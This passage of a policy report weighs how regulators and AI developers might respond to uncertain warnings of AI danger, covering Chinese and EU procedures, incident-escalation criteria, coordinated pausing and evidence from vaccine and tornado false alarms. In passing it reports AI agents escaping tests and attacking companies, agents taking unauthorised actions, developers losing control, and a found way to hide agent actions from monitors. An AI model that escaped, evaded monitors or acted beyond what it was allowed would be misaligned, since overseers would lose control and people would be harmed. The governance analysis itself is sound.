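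The proposal has the advantage of using an existing checkpoint. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge on the grounds that a developer acting alone only falls behind. The proposal would partly address that concern, because every developer that wanted to register a model in China would face the same rule. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision as a reason to write such commitments into law.

The main doubt is whether companies would comply. None of the three Chinese companies that promised a safety framework at the 2024 Seoul summit had published one, and a survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies which audit themselves may under-report, and that thresholds work only for dangers somebody has thought of. Tests at registration would also miss a model that escaped during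 development, unless regulators required earlier tests. The proposal also covers escalation better than de-escalation. For the recovery phase, it recommends investigations without blame, updated safeguards and practice exercises, but it sets no condition for bringing a suspended model back.

China has already restricted an AI tool because of warnings about what it might do. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's software, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. In February, the government warned through a database of software flaws that the agent's broad access could lead to unauthorised actions. In March, the national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

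Regulators acted on a possible loss of data, without waiting for a disaster. They also chose a narrow measure: a government can control what its own agencies install, and a false alarm would deprive only those agencies of a useful tool. Zhang and colleagues report no condition that would end the restrictions.

### When an incident should cross borders

Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the agents that escaped from tests in 2026 attacked companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States. No single government could see all of these cases. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which incidents governments should handle together. Under their proposal, governments would coordinate a response (escalate), share information or offer help (alert), or take no international action (discard).

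| Criterion | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|
| Did AI help to cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| Is the incident outside the scheme's scope, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights get out, or did a developer lose control? | If so, escalate at once |
| Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? | If so, assess them together |
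| What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale? | Level 4 or 5 counts towards escalation |
| Does containing the incident need international coordination? | Escalate if the harm is also at level 4 or 5 |
| Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Counts separately from severity |
| Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries? | If so, alert |

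The third criterion is the most useful for uncertain warnings, because it does not require any harm. It copies the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that acting early is justified when severe and irreversible harm is likely, there is little time to intervene, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. OpenAI's July incident would almost certainly qualify as a loss of control. Its June alert might have qualified too, depending on how much control a developer must lose to meet the criterion.

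Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten real or alleged incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One of the three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The authorities had not confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so the case failed the first criterion. That may be the right result for this plot, but the criterion places the burden of proof on whoever suspects that AI played a part, and investigators may need months to find out. A fourth outcome, keeping the case open until they know, would suit uncertain evidence better.

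The scheme was tested on only ten incidents, and the results depended on the assessors' judgement. It escalated a case of mass-produced sexual deepfakes and a case of psychological harm from chatbots, although neither reached level 4 in any single category on the written scale. Other assessors could easily have decided differently. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a plainer summary of the work, Gomez and Machado point out that some incidents leave no trace in any developer's systems. For example, intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered a cluster of Russian influence campaigns that used AI.

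Few countries are ready to run such a scheme. The World Internet Conference found that joint exercises and cross-border sharing of risk information were among the clearest gaps in the 24 countries it assessed.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place or whether either government has used the channel.

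The channel needs a shared rule for when to use it, and the three immediate triggers in Gomez and colleagues' third criterion would be a sensible start. A government could report that a model's weights had been stolen without admitting that anyone had come to harm. Loss of control is harder to agree on. If a government passed on every alert like OpenAI's in June, the other side would soon ignore its messages, but if it waited for a break-in, it would call too late. Between rivals, a false alarm that led one country to halt its training would also look like a trick.

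### Who decides, how fast, and how a measure ends

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, through the AI Office | Regulators that register models, and central authorities in an emergency |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Mostly the Commission, after release | The developer, before release |
| How fast | At least 21 days for a reply before any fine; interim measures if urgent | Assessment before release; weeks, in the OpenClaw case |
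| What ends a measure | Binding commitments can end the matter; Article 93 sets no end to a restriction | Governments must lift warnings once the danger has passed; no published condition for OpenClaw |

China can act faster, mainly because its regulators need less evidence. A model that fails its assessment never reaches the public, so nobody has to decide how dangerous it is after millions of people have come to rely on it. The assessment also burdens every developer, including the many whose models are harmless. The EU doesn't make developers wait, but it has to build a case against each dangerous model, and in its first four months it only asked questions.

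The EU's slower procedure helps when a warning is wrong. In June, Anthropic answered the US government's concern about Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could do the same things. A developer under investigation in the EU would have a legal right to submit such evidence before the Commission could fine it, and to see the documents the Commission was relying on. China's system would benefit from a similar right, because the official who decides that a model is dangerous may not know what other models can already do.

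China's law has the clearer rule for ending emergency measures. A government that has issued an emergency warning must withdraw it and lift the related measures as soon as the facts show that the emergency won't happen or the danger has passed. This works well for a typhoon, which visibly moves away. But an AI model that may have a dangerous ability doesn't become visibly safe, so without an agreed test, the duty to lift the measures might never take effect.

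In the EU, the Commission must close proceedings if it finds no grounds for a fine, but it can reopen them if the developer breaks its commitments, if the decision relied on false information or if the risk changes significantly. A regulator that can reopen a case has less reason to keep it open out of caution. Article 93 has no similar provision for lifting a restriction or withdrawal that the Commission has already imposed. If these measures expired after, say, three months, then to renew them the Commission would have to show again that the danger remained. Without an expiry date, the developer might have to prove that the danger had gone.

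## Proposals for AI developers to slow down together

European and Chinese regulators deal with one developer at a time. A developer that holds back a model because of an uncertain warning also has to think about its rivals, since it bears the whole burden and they share the benefit.

The invented numbers from the earlier worked example illustrate how this discourages holds. After one alarm, a deployment hold costs a developer 60 units and averts 98 units of expected harm. Suppose two companies have similar models, each has had one alarm, and harm from either model would fall equally on both companies. Each hold then averts 49 units of expected harm to each company. The table compares each outcome with neither company holding.

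| | Rival holds | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds** | Company +38, rival +38 | Company −11, rival +49 |
| **Company continues** | Company +49, rival −11 | Both 0 |

Whatever its rival does, a company is 11 units better off if it continues, so both continue, although each would gain 38 units if both held. When five companies share the harm, a company that holds alone is about 40 units worse off, but each is still 38 units better off if all five hold.

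A real company holding alone would probably do worse than this, because its customers can leave. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said of Google's newest model that people "were prepared to move to different platforms" for something better, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. OpenAI wrote that its September halt had a "real competitive cost" and gave this as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

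An agreement between the companies would solve only part of the problem. If the public bore nine-tenths of the harm, a joint hold would save each company about 10 units but cost it 60. The companies would then have no reason to agree to a hold, even if they trusted each other completely. A law could still require one, and liability for damage would make the companies take more of the harm into account.

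### Coordinated Pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme they called Coordinated Pausing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a study of US competition law, sets it out in five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it further. The developer also pauses work on similar models, keeps them off the market and publishes no related research.
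3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar models and research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, a failed test triggers a pause across the whole industry. The pause is the only response, and it covers development, release and publication together, so a weak warning and a strong one would be treated the same way. It has no time limit and would last until those who wanted to resume could show that the safeguards worked.

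Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a joint pause, from voluntary to legally required. Felstead assesses each under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade.

| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers promise nothing but face public pressure to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, tell each other about failures, and pause | Considerable |
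| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when any developer's model fails | Uncertain |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

When competitors agree to restrict output, US courts usually rule the agreement illegal without weighing its benefits, and a joint pause on new models looks like such an agreement. Courts are more lenient where an industry needs common rules to have a product at all, as when sports teams must agree on rules before they can play each other. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests might support a similar argument for AI. An administration that supported a pause could not remove the legal risk, since state attorneys general and private parties can also sue.

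Voluntary pausing is legally safe but does little to change the payoffs in the table. A legal requirement changes them without antitrust risk, but legislators have to pass it first.

### What has been tried

OpenAI's charter has long promised that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead points out that the charter does not define which projects qualify or what counts as close, and that an agreement to help a competitor could break antitrust law.

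Most cooperation so far has involved sharing information. Six large companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that set up an information-sharing arrangement in 2025. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models already available to the public, so the tests could not have caught a dangerous model before its release.

AI developers came closest to a coordinated pause in July 2026, when Anthropic halted some cybersecurity testing days after OpenAI stopped some of its own work. No agreement required either company to do so. A month later, the two companies publicly disagreed about whether a pause in training was necessary.

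Also in July, employees of AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the means to slow down to be ready before anyone needed them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures from frontier companies and stressed that the letter did not call for an immediate slowdown.

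Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that companies should slow down now. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive and attack, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, then making agreements with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

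Only the evaluators have made much progress. Six METR researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic and OpenAI for agreeing to let evaluators in, but said neither was giving them the full access it had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

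People also disagree about whether the US government needs a new law. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic regulation, and the project's researchers claim that the government could already require companies to pace development. A reader replied on the project's blog that no law allows this. The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend its newest models in June show that existing powers can take a model off the market. But those controls were blunt, and they restricted who could use a model, not who could train one.

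### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Amodei each published a plan. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes that all AI developers accept limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people, and that they show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. OpenAI argues that even a system designed to follow human intentions could escape control if it were far beyond human understanding.

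To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show monitorability, meaning that people can reliably tell what the model is doing. OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity and other evaluations. Eight days earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for perplexity as a measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over a long text not used in training. Perplexity is e raised to that number. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

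| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities expected, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to cross a first limit until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives his example of a milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. He sees some urgency because he thinks AI could start making fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 and expects current methods of checking models to get worse.

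### Amodei's proposal

Stanton (2026) gives a fuller account of Amodei's plan, an outline for legislation, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

| Principle | What the law would require or allow |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or deploying one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
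| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed testers examine models, and the government can block releases, training and internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get roughly the access that employees have |
| Speed limit | Developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors |
| Pacing | The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

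The power to block training is new. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had asked for government power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. Most of the 2026 incidents happened before release, so a power limited to deployment would not have covered them.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. This wait would cover half to three-quarters of the hypothetical four-month training cycle used earlier, compared with 12% for Anthropic's current 14 days.

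The law would mostly set a minimum. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he says compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care.

### Measuring the triggers and checking the answers

Because perplexity is a number, it is a clearer trigger than most thresholds in company frameworks, but it can't show that a model is dangerous. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit of 0.70 would mark how far a developer had gone but not which abilities its model would have. He lists other weaknesses, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*: developers use different test data, reasoning and other gains after pretraining do not lower the score, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

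Capability gains after pretraining matter most for a limit, because a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and then make the model much more capable through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own worst incidents involved what trained models did as agents, which a base model's prediction score does not measure. This is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations as well.

Developers normally try to score well on the test, but a limit would give a developer near it a reason to score worse, which it could do by leaving out training data that resembles the test. Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, reports that OpenAI's published figures come from a fixed sample of its own company code, and found no comparable figures from other laboratories. An outside auditor could keep a test text secret and score every model on it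 per character, since developers divide text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several tracking measures.

Monitorability would be a better test of safety, because outsiders could try to defeat the monitors. They could have agents hide forbidden actions and count how many the monitors catch. METR and Redwood Research could run this test, since they have already found one way to hide actions at OpenAI. OpenAI appears to have left open who would judge the results. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reported that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

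Amodei's plan specifies who would do the checking but is vaguer about its main trigger. The government could block a model that presents an "unacceptable risk to the public", but Stanton's account includes no measure of that risk. The burden of proof also seems to fall on the government. If tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous, as happened with biology in 2025, officials might lack grounds to block it. A "cannot rule out" rule in the legislation would close that gap.

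The wait needs no such proof, because it applies to every much more capable model. Its weakness is that it ends automatically if the agency does nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another proposed framework on similar grounds. Under that framework, a US government centre would test models before release, but developers could release them anyway if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on the centre having enough staff. Making the wait continue until the agency approved would shift the burden to developers, but an understaffed agency could then stop the industry by being slow. An automatic end is better, with a power for the agency to extend the wait, if the agency has enough staff to use that power.

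The plans also differ in how measures end. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer moves past a limit by demonstrating safeguards. Under Amodei's, the wait ends on a set date, and a block would end through an administrative process that Congress has yet to design. Congress should specify what a developer must show to have a block lifted.

### When one alarm stops everyone

A false alarm becomes more likely when any developer's failed test can stop the rest. The test in the worked example wrongly flags 10% of safe models, so if five developers each test a safe model, the chance that at least one model fails is 41%. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm the failure cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but the second test would also miss one in five of the dangerous models that the first had caught.

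Whether rivals should pause depends on how similar their models are to the flagged one. After one alarm, the flagged model has a 14% chance of being dangerous, and an unrelated model still has a 2% chance. If s is the probability that a rival's model is like the flagged one, its chance of being dangerous is 14% × s + 2% × (1 − s). This exceeds the switching point for access limits when s is above 13%, and for a hold only when s is above about 87%.

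When a single company's model raises an alarm, rivals should usually limit access to their own models and run the same test on them, pausing only if those tests also raise an alarm. Coordinated Pausing proposes that they pause immediately. That would be right if the alarm concerned an ability, such as hacking, that similar models almost certainly share, but wasteful if the cause was one company's faulty training tasks.

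An industry-wide hold also shifts some of the harm of a mistake from companies to their customers. Each company loses less because its customers cannot switch to a competitor. A hospital whose supplier withdraws a tool, however, loses the usual option of turning to another supplier. A joint hold should therefore cover new models and leave existing ones running where possible.

### Are the proposals too weak?

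Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called OpenAI's plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that a limit is not a permanent cap if it rises whenever developers show enough safeguards. Such a limit could still delay a model for years if the required evidence were demanding and someone independent judged it, so his criticism is strongest while there is no independent judge.

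Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. He called the waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The fifth principle is meant to control acceleration, but it is the least specific, so Yoon's objection holds until someone quantifies that principle.

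Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case. They argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies could carry on dangerously with official approval. Anthropic's pre-release checks missed serious misalignment in 2026, which supports their argument. The wait partly addresses their objection because it does not depend on a test result.

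Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stronger measure, a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive federal regulation. Like OpenAI's limits, the ban would need a measurable trigger, because somebody has to decide when a system has surpassed people. The pause has a clear end, but that end depends on legislation rather than on evidence that development has become safer. Congress could end the pause with weak rules or extend it indefinitely by failing to agree.

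### Could incumbents capture the rules?

Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who accused large companies of writing rules to exclude competitors, also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. The June suspension gives his complaint some support, since Anthropic's own evidence suggests it was a false alarm. Amodei's answer is a defined process that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions, which would be more convincing if it included a right to see the evidence and appeal.

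The opposite danger is that companies weaken the rules. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He said it had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock proposed writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

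Companies could also comply formally without changing what they do. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. He doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Embedded evaluators partly solve this problem because they can compare a company's reports with what its staff actually do.

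### Rivals at home and abroad

The *Financial Times* published its interview with Kavukcuoglu on the day the two plans appeared. He said that "being at the frontier is priority zero", according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). He credited recent gains in Google's models to AI that helps build its successors, the process Amodei wants to slow. He also said Google would keep humans overseeing that process because of the risk of losing control.

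These statements suggest that Google won't hold back merely because Anthropic has, but they don't show that it would refuse a common rule, since a company can put the frontier first and still accept limits that bind everyone. Amodei also concludes that one company's restraint won't make others hold back, and writes that a single defection is enough to put the public at risk. This favours his legislation over the shared commitments OpenAI calls for, which would also look much like the pausing agreement that Felstead considers legally risky.

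American law can't bind developers in China. Amodei would protect the US lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, guarding model weights, and cracking down on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. He estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If each 60-day wait delayed the next model by 60 days, a developer releasing three models a year would lose six months a year, and the lead could disappear within a year or two. The real delay should be smaller, since research would continue with older models during the wait. Mowshowitz thinks the US has more room to slow down than Amodei believes, and doubts that Chinese developers would advance the frontier as fast on their own.

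Legislation is unlikely to come soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Meanwhile, companies could adopt the least restrictive part of Coordinated Pausing, in which they tell each other about failed tests and run the same tests on their own models. Each company would then decide alone whether to pause, so they would not be agreeing to restrict output. They would still need legal advice on what they shared, because exchanging commercially sensitive information can also break competition law.

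## What mistaken warnings do to trust

A hold on a safe model can do lasting damage if it makes people pay less attention to the next warning. That fear is behind the charge that OpenAI cried wolf over GPT-2. Even a small loss of trust can change which response is best. In the earlier worked example, a deployment hold after one alarm is better than access limits by only 6 units. If a false hold also lost more than about 7 units through reduced trust, access limits would be the better choice. A hold on a dangerous model averts 700 units, so a false hold would lose 7 units on average if it made people one percentage point less likely to act on the next real danger.

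There have been too few public warnings about AI for anyone to detect a change that small. Researchers have looked for the effect after a vaccine pause and thousands of tornado warnings, and have tried to produce it in the laboratory.

### The vaccine pause of 2021

On 13 April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six women had developed a rare disorder, later named thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS), which combines blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, with a shortage of platelets. The agencies changed their advice three more times over the next 13 months.

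| Date | Known cases | Doses given | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2021 | 6 | Over 6.8 million | Pause | Time to review the cases and alert doctors |
| 23 April 2021 | 15, 3 of them fatal | 8.0 million | Resume for all adults, with a warning | Benefits outweighed the expected harm |
| 16 December 2021 | 54, 8 of them fatal | 14.1 million | Prefer the mRNA vaccines made by Pfizer and Moderna | They were safer, more effective and now plentiful |
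| 5 May 2022 | 60, 9 of them fatal | Over 18 million | Restrict to people who can't or won't take another vaccine | The rate of cases had not fallen appreciably |

The trigger was weak evidence, fewer than one case per million doses. CDC and FDA (2021) said they were acting "out of an abundance of caution", but also that doctors needed to know what to look for before more patients arrived, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, may be dangerous in this disorder.

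The agencies also said that a committee of outside experts would meet the following day, that the FDA would review its analysis, and that the pause would last until that process was complete. They did not say which findings would end the pause.

The committee met on 14 April and again on 23 April, when it voted 10 to 4 to resume. It compared the two kinds of harm and did not require proof that the vaccine was safe (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*). Resuming at half the earlier pace would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths from COVID-19 over six months and cause about 26 cases of TTS. Vaccinating only people aged 50 and over would cut the expected TTS cases to two, but would prevent only 54 to 257 deaths.

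The comparison was much closer for younger women. A million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent about 297 hospital admissions and six deaths in the following month, and cause about seven cases of TTS. Three of the first 15 patients had died, so one or two of those seven might die. The four members who voted against wanted a stronger warning for this group but did not object to resuming itself.

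The first reports had understated the danger. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports that 39 of the 54 patients known by December had received the vaccine before the pause. That is nearly five cases per million doses, more than five times the rate the first six reports implied. Symptoms took one to two weeks to appear, and the later count used a somewhat broader definition. A developer that pauses after a handful of incidents should expect the same lag, as OpenAI found in 2026 when a wider review turned up many more cases of unauthorised activity by its agents.

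Even so, the decision to resume stands up well. In December, the committee still judged the vaccine better than no vaccine for every group of adults. The biggest change since April was in the supply of alternatives. The mRNA vaccines were scarce in April, and a restriction would have left some people without a vaccine. By December they were easy to get, so the same rare disorder justified a stricter measure, which the committee approved 15 to 0.

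When the FDA restricted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in May 2022, it had counted 60 cases among 18 million recipients, according to CIDRAP's *FDA limits J&J COVID vaccine as dose shortage looms*. The agency's reasons, reproduced by HSToday, were that the rate of cases had not fallen appreciably, that nobody knew who was most at risk, and that patients could deteriorate quickly despite prompt treatment. People could still get the vaccine if the others were unavailable or medically unsuitable, or if they would otherwise go unvaccinated, according to the Indian Health Service's *FDA Limits Use of Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine to Certain Individuals* (2022).

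One stated purpose of the pause was to save lives by alerting doctors, and it may not have been achieved. Five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did three of the 15 vaccinated afterwards. These numbers are too small to show that treatment got worse, but they are no evidence that alerting doctors saved lives. Oliver and colleagues attribute this to how fast the worst clots progress.

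### What happened to confidence

The warning was true, so the pause shows how people react when officials stop something on limited evidence and restart it ten days later, not how they react to a false alarm.

MacNeil and colleagues report that the share of people willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% on 19 April, while between 56% and 68% were willing to take an mRNA vaccine. After the announcement, 37% thought the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, down 15 points from a few days earlier.

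Polls gave conflicting results on whether the damage spread to other vaccines. In one, 40% of respondents said they were more likely to get vaccinated than a month before, and another 36% reported no change. In a survey by the pharmacy chain CVS Health, about half of unvaccinated respondents said the pause had made them less likely to take any brand. Both polls relied on people's own reports of how their minds had changed, which are unreliable.

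Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, asked different people the same question every day. Their two online surveys ran from 30 March to 13 May and reached 89,083 adults, of whom 56,193 were unvaccinated. They counted anyone who planned to delay or refuse vaccination as hesitant. Among the unvaccinated, the hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then stopped rising. They concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination.

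The rise in hesitancy before the pause most likely occurred because willing people got vaccinated and left the unvaccinated group. Those who remained were more hesitant on average, even if nobody had changed their mind. Multiplying the hesitant share by the share of adults who were still unvaccinated corrects for this. Hesitant people then made up about 42% of all adults surveyed before the pause, 43% during it and 40% afterwards. This near-constant share supports the conclusion of Salmon and colleagues better than their own daily trend does.

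Only about 5% to 7% of the people who reached the surveys' opening page took part, and there was no comparison group that went through the same weeks without a pause. Some groups also differed from the average. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling before the pause, then rose during it and levelled off afterwards, so the pause may have interrupted a real decline in their hesitancy.

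About a third of the adults in the second survey had not heard of the pause. Of those who had, fewer than half could say without prompting that the reason was blood clots. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, also found gaps in unvaccinated people's understanding of the CDC's explanation.

The pause was probably hardest on people with few alternatives. Most local vaccination programmes had reserved the one-dose vaccine mainly for people who were homeless or housebound, because it was hard to bring them back for a second dose. Most other people could switch to an mRNA vaccine, which may be why the loss of confidence was largely limited to one brand. A hold on one company's AI model might likewise hurt the company more than it hurts confidence in AI, if customers have another supplier.

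### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. The proportion of warnings that are false alarms varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people respond less to warnings where that proportion is higher.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They controlled for factors such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

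They also estimated that false alarms and advance notice had opposite effects of about the same size, so the Weather Service could not save lives by warning more freely. The gain from catching more tornadoes would be lost because people would respond less to warnings. This evidence is strong in that it doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but it is indirect because casualty figures don't show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it.

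Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned households within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what people had done, completing 804 interviews. People were less likely to have taken any protective action in counties where a larger share of the past three years' warnings had been false. Their estimate implies that a ten-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm ratio cut the odds of acting by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

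Strangely, these people had not noticed how common false alarms were. When asked to rate their frequency in their area from one to ten, 65% answered one or two, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most of the places surveyed. Their answers did not predict what they did. People might learn from experience without keeping count, but a county's false-alarm ratio may also reflect some other difference between counties, such as the kind of storms they get.

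The 804 interviews are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because everyone interviewed about the same event lived in the same county and so had the same false-alarm ratio. The study therefore compares at most 17 ratios, but its regression appears to treat each interview as separate evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Also, only 11% of the households approached took part.

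*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found little sign that false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. It used four online surveys in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016, with 4,162 participants. Neither the county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning. On average, participants estimated the false-alarm ratio at 39%, but the true average for their counties was about 87%.

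People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted on a warning. One explanation is that people who follow warnings closely act on them more and notice more of the false ones. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen next time, and the feelings that rose most were relief and gratitude. But 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings.

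Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two surveys of behaviour. On the published figures, the margins of error in Lim and colleagues' study exclude a fall of more than about 6% in the odds of acting for each ten-point rise in false alarms, whereas Trainor and colleagues estimated a fall of 18%. Four differences between the studies probably matter more than chance.

- Nearly all the counties in the southeastern study had very high false-alarm ratios, and in about 30% of cases every warning had been false. People may react to a rise from 40% to 70% but not to one from 85% to 95%.
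- Lim and colleagues compared counties within the same state. Trainor and colleagues compared places from Oklahoma to the Bronx, which differ in many other ways.
- Trainor and colleagues asked about an event a few weeks old, while the online surveys relied on older memories.
- The telephone interviews came before most people received tornado warnings on their mobile phones, and covered only households with landlines.

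A fifth possibility is that false alarms affect how well people respond more than whether they respond. Someone who looks out of the window for five minutes before sheltering might die because of the delay, but would still count as having acted in either survey.

The evidence therefore favours a real effect of false alarms, though its size is uncertain and it may be absent in some places. Both tornado surveys cite work by Ripberger and colleagues, who found that missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the Weather Service and made people less inclined to respond. A forecaster who warns less often to protect the service's credibility will miss more tornadoes and may lose that credibility anyway. Lim and colleagues advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning.

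### Salting the roads

An experiment can vary the false alarms and hold everything else constant. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, gave participants a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid. Over a series of rounds, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice or risk leaving them untreated.

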